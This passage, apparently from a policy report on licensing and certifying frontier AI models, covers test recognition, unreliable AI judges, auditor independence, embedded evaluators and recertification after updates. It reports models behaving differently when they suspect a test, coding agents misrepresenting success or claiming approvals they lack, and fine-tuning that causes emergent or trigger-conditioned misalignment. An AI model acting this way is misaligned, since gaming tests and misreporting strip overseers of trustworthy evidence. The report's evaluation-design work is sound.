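Li and colleagues showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. Given one of each, the models rated the test as more test-like between 76 and 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The newest model from each of the three large American developers did best. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no test recognition to nearly American levels within a few months.

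A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. Some developers therefore look for signs of recognition in the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic found such signs, linked to a choice the model made, in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32 and 36 percent for three earlier models. But the paper criticises Anthropic for not reporting whether recognition made the model behave better or worse, which is what a certifier most needs to know.

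Evidence is mixed on how much a model's behaviour changes when it believes it is being tested. Anthropic saw only modest effects in Claude Sonnet 5, even though the model often mentioned that it might be in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) added one line to a task, telling the model that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7 percent of runs instead of 34 percent, while Fable 5.1 went only from 57 to 53 percent. This was a quick experiment on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that a developer's next model can react quite differently from its last.

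Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured raised its score substantially, and telling it the wrong purpose lowered the score. If a model thinks it is taking a coding test, it may ignore a safety warning that it would heed in real use.

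A certifier therefore can't correct a score by subtracting a standard amount for recognition, but it can work out how bad the problem might be. Suppose a model recognises 90 percent of the tests and behaves perfectly on those. Then only 300 of 3,000 clean results are evidence of how it behaves in use, and the upper bound on its failure rate is 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

Comparing a candidate with an older reference model may not correct for test recognition. Suppose both models give no harmful answers when they recognise a test. If the reference gives harmful answers to 1 percent of dangerous requests in real use and recognises 10 percent of tests, its measured rate is 0.9 percent. A candidate with a true rate of 2 percent that recognises 60 percent of tests has a measured rate of 0.8 percent. The candidate looks slightly safer than the reference even though it gives harmful answers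 twice as often in real use. Testers should therefore measure recognition in both models before they compare the scores.

Evaluators should sometimes report no result when a model appears to know it is being tested. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often said that it was being tested, and the company did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in a real emergency (quoted in Willison, 2025). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator also declined to give an alignment assessment for this reason. A licensing law should allow a verdict of "inconclusive" and specify whether a model can be sold while that verdict stands.

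### Judges that disagree

AI judges can disagree with people and with each other. *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can build working web applications, compared four AI judges with three human reviewers. The humans agreed with each other on 89 to 94 percent of the steps they checked. Three of the AI judges agreed with each other on 86 to 88 percent, but the fourth, GPT-5.2, agreed with them on only 33 to 39 percent. The AI judges also varied a lot in how often they agreed with the humans, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so most often.

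If failures are rare, a useless judge can still agree with experts on most answers. When 1 percent of answers are harmful, a judge that labels every answer safe agrees with the experts 99 percent of the time. The certifier needs separate figures for the share of harmful answers the judge catches and the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags.

Suppose a judge catches 95 percent of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 answers, 100 are harmful. The judge flags 95 of those and 495 harmless ones, so the measured rate is 5.9 percent, almost six times the true rate. In principle the certifier can correct this:

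(5.9 − 5) ÷ (95 − 5) = 0.01, or 1 percent

But if the judge actually flags 5.5 percent of harmless answers and the certifier believes it flags 5 percent, the corrected estimate of the harmful-answer rate is about 1.5 percent instead of 1 percent. Experts would have to mark about 7,300 harmless answers to measure the judge's false-positive rate to within half a percentage point. It would be much less work for them to read the roughly 590 flagged answers, plus a sample of the rest to estimate how many harmful ones the judge missed.

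### Comparing the remedies

Secret tests that change regularly are the standard answer to leaks and training on the test. They do much less to stop a model from recognising that it is being tested, because a new question can still look like a test question. Changing the questions also makes scores hard to compare, since this year's may be harder than last year's. The certifier can run a frozen reference model on both sets to measure the difference in difficulty.

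Realistic tests are harder for a model to distinguish from real use. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had recent OpenAI models write a new final reply for each of about 100,000 conversations that volunteers had made public in 2023 and 2024. They compared how often 19 kinds of bad behaviour occurred in these replies and in real use. For three recent models, the predicted rates were off by a factor of about three on average, which is good given the age of the conversations. Outsiders can use the same data without seeing anybody's private messages.

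This method is not precise enough for a close decision, though. If the limit is 1 percent and the prediction is 0.5 percent, the real rate could easily be 1.5 percent. The errors were about 37 times larger for the failures most connected with agents, which carry out long tasks with tools. Ordinary conversations also include few skilled attackers, so the method is much better suited to common failures than to weapons-related ones.

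Access to a model's internals can help testers directly counter its recognition of tests. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in tests as it did with real users. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes similar work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic suppressed some of the internal signals linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more.

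This is probably the best available evidence that some good scores depend on recognition of the test. But suppressing a signal may also disturb the model in other ways, so the new score doesn't necessarily reflect its true behaviour. Testers also need specialist skills and access to the model's weights.

An easier check is to read the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises the test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, recommends that policymakers ensure this reasoning stays readable to humans. However, a model may recognise a test without writing that down, so reasoning that never mentions a test doesn't establish that the model failed to recognise one.

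A certifier can check the model in real use after release, which is the remedy closest to the one that caught Volkswagen. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Selena Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents, some from a public dataset and some from the research lab Transluce's own work. In about 2 percent of sessions, the agent seriously misrepresented its success, and in about 2 percent it evaded monitoring, for example by claiming an approval it did not have. A certifier can compare such rates with the model's test scores. If the model does much worse in use, the test needs fixing before the next model is tested.

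Checks after release come too late to prevent a catastrophe, and they raise privacy problems. For a coding assistant or a customer-service bot, a modest secret test followed by spot checks is probably the best use of a certifier's money. Expensive elicitation and access to internals are most worth paying for with weapons, because the certifier can't wait for evidence from real use.

### Secret tests and the right to contest a result

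A developer can't easily contest the result of a test if it isn't allowed to see the questions. Suppose a regulator refuses to approve a model because the model gave harmful answers to six of 500 secret questions. The developer may suspect that two of the answers were harmless, or that the judge misread them, but it can't make that case without seeing the questions. But if the regulator reveals the questions, the developer can train its next model to refuse them.

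A US federal appeals court dealt with a similar conflict in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). The president had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell its wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. The court held that the government must show the company the unclassified evidence behind the order and give it a chance to reply. It did not require the government to reveal classified evidence, so a developer might get much less help from this ruling if the tests were classified.

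The EPA's response to Volkswagen suggests a partial solution. *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015), published by the convenience store trade association NACS, reports that the agency would no longer rely only on laboratory tests. An EPA official said that it would not tell manufacturers what the extra tests were. Withholding this information was fairly reasonable because the emissions limit stayed public, and a company that builds a clean car doesn't need to know which road the testers will use.

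An AI regulator can publish the pass criterion, the scoring rules and some worked examples while keeping the questions secret. School examinations work this way, with a public syllabus, old papers for practice and a procedure for appeals. The comparison is weaker when the criterion is vague. If experts disagree about what counts as serious help, the worked examples have to cover borderline cases so that developers can tell what the rule requires.

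If the regulator refuses certification, it can show the developer only the questions that led to the refusal. In the example, this uses up six of the 500 questions, and experts could replace those six in a few days. An independent reviewer with security clearance could then hear both sides. The regulator could also offer a second set of secret questions, but it would have to count this as another attempt and apply the stricter limit that repeated attempts require.

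A false pass is harder to contest than a wrongful refusal. The developer has no reason to complain, and members of the public who suspect a mistake would need to see the questions the model passed, which might be the whole set. Secrecy also makes flawed questions harder to find. According to peralice, a task in the public benchmark Terminal-Bench had flaws that models could exploit, and outsiders had documented them. Nobody outside the certifier could do that for a secret test, so the reviewer should examine a random sample of passes as well as every refusal a developer appeals.

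## Appointing, paying and checking the testers

When the test questions are secret, the public has to rely on the testers. In many industries the company being tested chooses and pays them, so a tester who reports bad results may lose a client. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured the effect of this conflict of interest.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has made its most polluting factories submit a yearly environmental audit. Most of the factories in the experiment's category hired a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial with all 473 such factories in two industrial regions. Half of them carried on as before. For the other half, the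 researchers and the regulator changed four things:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

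Under the old rules, auditors reported suspiciously many readings just below the legal limit. When the engineers repeated a sample of those readings, they found that 29 percent of the audits had falsely put a factory within the limit. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 percent, to roughly 6 percent of audits.

Average pollution from the factories then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop compared with the differences between factories. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to lose from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large violations.

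Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new ones. The old system already had safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit a factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught cheating could lose the right to audit. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, less than the researchers thought an honest one would cost, so some auditors were probably inventing numbers.

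Because the four changes were made together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. A government that copied only the central fund might get a much smaller effect. The auditors in Gujarat also knew how to measure smoke and waste water and only needed a reason to report what they found, whereas an AI tester who reports honestly can still be wrong.

Repeat checks should be easier for AI than for factories, because a certifier can freeze a model, whereas a factory's emissions change from week to week. But the regulator would have to repeat a larger share of the tests if there are few of them. When engineers repeat 20 percent of readings at random, an auditor who falsifies ten has an 89 percent chance of having at least one repeated (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>). A dishonest AI certifier who issues only five certificates a year would have a 67 percent chance of being checked at that rate.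 Repeating half the tests would raise that to 97 percent.

### Public laboratory or private certifier

A government laboratory has no clients to lose and can use classified information about weapons. But Gujarat turned to private auditors because people thought the state's own inspections had failed. A government laboratory also has to compete with AI companies for staff while paying government salaries, and a minister who wants a launch to go ahead can put pressure on it.

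*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) favours private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, partly because its authors doubt that governments alone would have the expertise and speed. Six of the 48 authors worked for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, non-government groups that test frontier models and would presumably get some of this work. That is a reason for caution about the recommendation, although the paper also proposes a non-profit body to police the auditors. This body would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the accountants of American listed companies. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could strike off bad auditors.

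The licensed verifiers in the *FRONTIER Act* would work under similar supervision. This requires a government that understands the work well enough to notice when it is done badly. The FAA lacked that understanding when it delegated most of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing. It might be sensible for a public laboratory to run the weapons tests, because they involve secret information, and for private auditors to check company procedures and everyday failures.

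### Choosing the tester and paying the bill

Random assignment requires several testers who could each do the job. If a regulator had five and two had conflicts of interest, it could still pick at random from the other three, and the developer could not choose the most lenient one.

AI companies currently choose their own testers. OpenAI selected four outside assessors in November 2026, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses that OpenAI must approve each member of the Transluce team. OpenAI can screen the team members for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Outside testers need such screening before they see unreleased models, but under a licensing law the regulator should do it, and the company should be allowed to object on stated grounds.

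One reason to make industry pay is that the companies create the risk and have the money. The main objection is that testers come to depend on them. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

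Gujarat paid auditors from a central fund, so they did not negotiate their fees with the factories they audited. A levy on AI developers could do the same for AI testers. A levy of 0.1 percent on a company with $50 billion in revenue would raise $50 million a year. The industry could still lobby to cut the levy or soften the tests, so the law should set the rate, and the certifier should earn the same fee for a fail as for a pass.

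Some evaluators avoid the problem by taking no fee. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, took no payment for a recent study of Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models. Transluce has similar terms with OpenAI. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so donations can fund a serious organisation, but a licensing scheme that has to run every year can't count on them.

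Testers can also have non-financial ties to AI companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check at all, because an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw, METR has too few people, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has given METR.

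Gyges is right about the authority, because a company that lets evaluators in voluntarily can also ask them to leave, and only a law can change that. The social ties are harder to address, because few people understand frontier models and many of those people know each other. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial relationships and making people wait before they move between an AI company and an auditor. Both recommendations are reasonable, but a waiting period would make qualified testers even scarcer.

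### Who volunteers for a certificate

In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from the company TRUSTe, which was supposed to show that they handled personal data properly. The economist Benjamin Edelman compared sites with and without the seal, using safety ratings from a separate service that looked for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. The sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy.

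Shady sites had more to gain from looking respectable, and TRUSTe did little to keep them out. Its seal therefore attracted bad sites rather than making sites worse, an effect economists call adverse selection. Edelman found that a rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements did not have this problem. In 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission accused TRUSTe of skipping more than 1,000 of the yearly checks it had promised, and TRUSTe settled for $200,000.

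An opt-in AI certificate could have the same result. Suppose 20 of 100 developers are careless. All 20 apply for a certificate because they need the reputation, but only half of the 80 careful ones do. The table below shows the result if the certifier passes 90 percent of careful applicants and is either lax or strict with careless ones.

| Certifier | Careless developers it passes | Careless share of certified developers | Careless share of uncertified developers |
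|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 18 of 20 | 33 percent | 4 percent |
| Strict | 4 of 20 | 10 percent | 27 percent |

With the lax certifier, a customer would do better to choose an uncertified developer. Ball's scheme, which protects certified developers from lawsuits, would probably attract those who most expect to be sued. This is a problem if certifiers are lax, and certifiers who compete for developers' business have a reason to be. Making certification compulsory removes the problem of who volunteers, but a lax certifier would then pass nearly every developer.

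### What the tester gets to see

About 300,000 women received breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). European law required a certificate from an approved private body, and PIP used the German firm TÜV Rheinland. TÜV reviewed the design documents and the company's quality system, and visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008.

It announced all eight visits, and it did not test the implants or check PIP's purchase records. For most of that decade, PIP was filling implants with a cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design, and its staff hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. Checking the invoices might have exposed this, because a factory that buys too little medical gel for the implants it sells must be using something else.

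The fraud came out after French surgeons reported that an unusual number of implants were rupturing. Inspectors from the French medicines regulator found the unapproved silicone at the factory in March 2010. The European Union has since required certifiers of such devices to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples.

An AI developer could similarly submit one model for certification and serve customers another, or leave an embarrassing training run out of the certification file. A certifier could copy the model from the company's live servers without notice and check that it matches the certified version. It could also compare the company's computing bills with its list of training runs. These checks require no new science, but the certifier would need the right to enter the company's premises and inspect its systems and records.

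Testers who can access only the finished model may also start too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the July attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside the company before release, and the danger depends partly on how well the company monitors it.

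Two companies have therefore begun to let evaluators work inside the company. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and desks. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access. Accenture also sells services built on Anthropic's models. American law restricts this kind of side business for auditors of listed companies.

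OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, announcing work with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

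Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research's team must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it and is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

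Employees are important because they know where to look. Six newcomers could search a large company's files for months without learning that a monitoring system had been off for a week, while an engineer could tell them in a minute. An engineer who has to go through the employer first may not bother or may be afraid to.

### What the tester may publish

The agreements also differ in what the evaluators can tell the public.

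| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | A team for six weeks |
| The company may remove | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Further limits | None announced | Employees' statements need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | No results about models that only OpenAI uses |
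| The evaluator may reveal | Whether its findings depended on removed material | How removals and refused confirmations limit its conclusions | What access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

Apollo Research considers the right to explain its limits essential (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). That right lets Apollo tell readers that something is missing, but not what it is. If an engineer described a serious failure and OpenAI declined to confirm it, the public would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

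The first big test of these terms came on November 5. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other AI developers go faster.

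Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the full version. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4. White (2026) accepted that the removals make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11 and pointing out that a reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee.

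Byrne's argument is stronger. Anthropic's worry about rivals is plausible, and a faster race would be bad for safety too, but the worry applies much less to disclosure to a few people who have promised secrecy than to publication. A licensing law could require every certifier to give its full report to the regulator. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest giving the complete text to the company's board and sometimes to regulators. Transluce's full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management but still belongs to the organisation under review.

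METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold, a finding that a company with a veto over reports might have blocked.

Companies also want time to fix problems before anyone reads about them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, lists this among the seven principles OpenAI wants assessors to follow. A delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could use, but it should not let a company launch the model while customers don't know about the finding.

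### Levels of assurance

Two certificates can carry the same verdict after very different amounts of checking. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe how thorough the checking was. At level 1, which they consider the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions are mostly limited to a particular system. At level 2, they see more non-public information, take less on trust and examine the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

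The paper recommends level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 soon for the leading developers. A level describes how thoroughly the auditors investigated, so a model that failed a level 2 audit could be more dangerous than one that passed at level 1. TÜV's work at PIP would have ranked low on this scale because it depended on what the company chose to show. Even a level 2 audit could still miss a fraud like PIP's. The certificate should therefore state the level next to the verdict.

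Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of auditing is premature. Companies rarely make precise claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and there are no settled methods for checking such claims, so an auditor has to rely on private judgement. Cotra wants the evidence made public so that other researchers can argue about it and standards can develop. This is a strong objection to certificates about the risk of losing control, but a weaker one to certificates about matters of fact, such as whether the model on the company's servers is the one that passed.

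### Who pays for a wrong certificate

PIP went bankrupt in 2010, so many of the women sued TÜV. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, asked the German courts for €40,000. They consulted the European Court of Justice, which ruled in 2017 that a certifier had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But it had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not comply. The court left it to national law whether patients could claim damages. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim.

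In France, a court in Toulon ordered TÜV to compensate women in 2013, but an appeal court reversed that in 2015. France's highest court reopened the case in 2018, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV had been negligent, the opposite of the German result over the same eight visits. TÜV maintained throughout that it had followed the rules and that PIP had deceived it.

An AI law can avoid some of this by listing what a certifier must do. Without such a list, a court has to decide years later what a careful certifier would have done, in a field where practice changes every few months.

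It also has to decide how much liability a certifier should bear. If a certifier bears none, or almost none as in the *FRONTIER Act*, it risks only its reputation and its licence by being careless. If liability is unlimited, a certifier with $20 million in assets still could not pay for $1 billion of damage, so liability beyond the first $20 million would do little to deter carelessness, and cautious firms might refuse the work.

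Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for auditors who follow established best practice, as long as victims still have someone to sue. Under such a rule, a certifier could be liable for skipping a required check, such as an unannounced visit, but not for missing a danger that competent testers would also have missed. The law could require the certifier to carry insurance, which would give the insurer its own reason to ask how the tests went. The developer should remain liable whether or not the certifier is, because it built the model and earns most of the money.

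### Too few qualified testers

METR's study of one question at Anthropic involved about fifteen interviews and took the equivalent of two and a half people working full time for eleven weeks. If a law required studies of that size for four risks at ten developers, twice a year, the 80 studies a year would take about 2,200 person-weeks, or nearly 50 people working full time.

That is a small number by the standards of accountancy, but these people would need to understand frontier models, and the companies they would inspect can pay them far more. METR already has to serve both Anthropic and OpenAI, and demand will grow because Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Deep access also makes a small organisation worth attacking. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

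Britain has tried to plan for the shortage. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies selling AI assurance in the UK, worth about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. It forecast that this could grow to more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to the use of AI come down. These figures offer limited reassurance to a regulator of frontier AI, because independent third-party firms make up a fairly small part of the market, and checking a bank's loan software is very different from testing whether a model can help make a virus.

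The department thought standards were still too unsettled to certify assurance methods or accredit the firms that use them, so it planned to begin with the people who do the assessments. A group of experts would write a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills an assessor needs, which could later become the basis for professional certification. This is slow, and the government that published the plan has since left office. But Britain's order of work makes sense, because a licence for testers means little until somebody can say what a qualified tester knows.

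Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said of Anthropic's programme that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reported. Repeatable tests would also help a small workforce do more, because a less experienced team can rerun a test that an expert designed, much as Gujarat's engineers went back to the same chimneys.

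## Keeping a certificate valid when the model changes

If a certifier finishes testing a model on Friday and the developer releases an update on Monday, the certificate covers only Friday's version. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) sensibly proposes that an update reopens only the evidence whose object, conditions or assumptions it changes. If the developer replaces a safety filter, for example, the certifier has to repeat the tests that relied on the filter, but a finding about what the training data contained still stands.

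| What changes | Do the old results still count? |
|---|---|
| The weights, through further training | Only as background evidence |
| The developer's standing instructions | Mostly for what the model can do, but not for what it refuses |
| Tools | Only for tasks that don't involve the new tool |
| Memory of earlier conversations | Only for new users |
| Safety filters | For the model alone, but not for the whole service |
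| Fine-tuning by a customer | For the original model, but not for the customer's version |
| Release of the weights | Only for the model alone, and only if testers also tried to remove its safeguards |

Most of these changes don't alter the weights, so a certifier that only checked the model file would miss them. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends testing the complete configuration people will use, because memory, tool policies and workflows can each change behaviour. Memory is the hardest to test because it changes with every conversation. After a few months, two customers' copies of the same certified assistant may behave differently. A certifier can try several sample memories, including one an attacker has filled with misleading notes, but it can't test every customer's.

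### How narrow training can change a whole model

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a fairly small set of examples, usually to suit it to one job. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code containing security holes. They then asked it eight questions unrelated to programming. It gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original model never did. Some answers told users to electrocute themselves or called for the eradication of humanity, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the user had asked for insecure code for teaching purposes.

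In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment at OpenAI and got the same effect from bad advice in eight other fields. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested bank robbery to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than obviously wrong advice, and it is harder for a certifier to spot in a training file. About 200 good examples seemed to repair a model trained on insecure code.

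Later work makes the repair look less reliable. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained one model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. Forty safe examples seemed to undo the effect of the risky advice, and the model then resisted a second round of it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round of risky advice affected the model again.

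A repaired model can still misbehave in particular situations. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90 percent of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. When the researchers told it to format its answers as Python code, the rate rose to 25 percent. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers in 8.7 percent of cases when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

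Further training helped. After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 good examples, GPT-4o had a rate of only about 0.4 percent with the Python format, still ten times its rate without it. A certifier that asked only the usual questions would have found almost nothing wrong with any of these models.

Fine-tuning worsens some models' behaviour much more than others'. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight downloadable models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result, Ministral-3-14B averaged 0.57 and Qwen3.8-27B averaged 0.001. The training method changed only some parts of the Qwen model, so its low score may not mean that it is robust. The usual eight test questions also missed some changes. Models trained on insecure code averaged zero on them even though they had become more discriminatory.

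Fine-tuning a model even on harmless data can weaken its refusals. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on about 14,600 ordinary questions and answers, then sent them 440 unsafe requests. Both models complied with far more of the requests than before. Two versions of a Llama model, trained with the same data and settings but different random starting points, complied with 73 percent and 82 percent of the requests. A developer that repeats a certified training procedure exactly may therefore still get a different model.

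Many companies let customers fine-tune a model on the company's computers. *SafeTuneBed* (2025) explains that these companies implicitly assume the model's refusals will survive the customer's training. The experiments suggest that this is a bad assumption, so a certificate should exclude customers' versions unless the company tests each one. Dubiński and colleagues found most problems when test questions resembled the training data. The company has the customer's training file, so it can write some questions of this kind.

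### Retesting every version

Since 1995, the United States and Canada have validated cryptographic modules, the hardware and software that encrypt data. US federal agencies must buy validated ones. An accredited laboratory tests a particular version, and government staff review the laboratory's report. Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026), in *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, write that software modules now change every few weeks or months, while validation has taken up to two years. They attribute the delays to a shortage of staff, incomplete submissions and unclear documentation.

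NIST notes that security experts tell agencies to install patches promptly, but a patch can void the validation of the configuration. An agency that wants to follow the validation rule therefore has a reason to keep running old software with known vulnerabilities.

Officials have tried several ways around this. *The NCCoE's Automation of the CMVP* (2024), by the testing laboratory atsec, reports that the programme issued interim two-year certificates after a less rigorous review. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2024) provides separate routes for smaller changes, such as a new brand name or a fix for a published vulnerability. FedRAMP (2025), which sets security rules for cloud services that federal agencies use, generally prefers patched software without validation to validated software with known flaws. Providers that rely on unvalidated updates must show that new major versions are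 submitted for validation within six months of release. FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) adds that this permission does not cover new algorithms in an update.

The queue was still long in July 2026, when FedRAMP counted 285 modules under review and 234 in laboratory testing. All certificates under the previous standard were due to lapse on September 21. A provider whose replacement module was still in the queue could switch to another validated module, keep the old one, or start using the replacement before it was validated. It had to record the risk if it chose either of the last two. NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) had 181 entries on November 30, one of which had been waiting for review since August 2025. NIST is automating parts of the process, which should help.

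An AI regulator could adopt FedRAMP's distinction by letting developers release urgent fixes before testing but requiring tests before they release new abilities. *Zen or the Art of FIPS Certificate Maintenance*, from atsec, describes an older rule that required a full validation if more than 30 percent of the security-relevant features changed. An AI regulator could not copy that rule, because the size of a change to a model's weights is a poor guide to its effect. Researchers have produced emergent misalignment by adding a tiny number of adjustable values to a model.

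### Approving changes in advance

The FDA lets makers of AI medical devices submit a change plan with their first application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will develop and validate them, and their likely impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new marketing application (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024). The current version of the guidance dates from August 2025.

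For example, the maker of a program that looks for tumours in X-rays might plan to retrain it for a new brand of scanner. The plan could require the new version to find at least 95 percent of the tumours in a fixed set of images before any hospital gets it.

Such a plan works when the company can describe the change and measure whether it succeeded. An AI developer could write one for its weapons filter, with separate limits on the dangerous answers it lets through and the ordinary biology questions it blocks. The developer could not write one for its next base model, because nobody can list that model's abilities in advance.

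### Certifying the process

The FDA approves a drug's manufacturing process and inspects factories, and the company tests samples from each batch instead of repeating its clinical trials. American rules require approval before a major change to the process. Some moderate changes can go ahead 30 days after the company notifies the FDA, unless the agency objects, and the company lists minor changes in an annual report.

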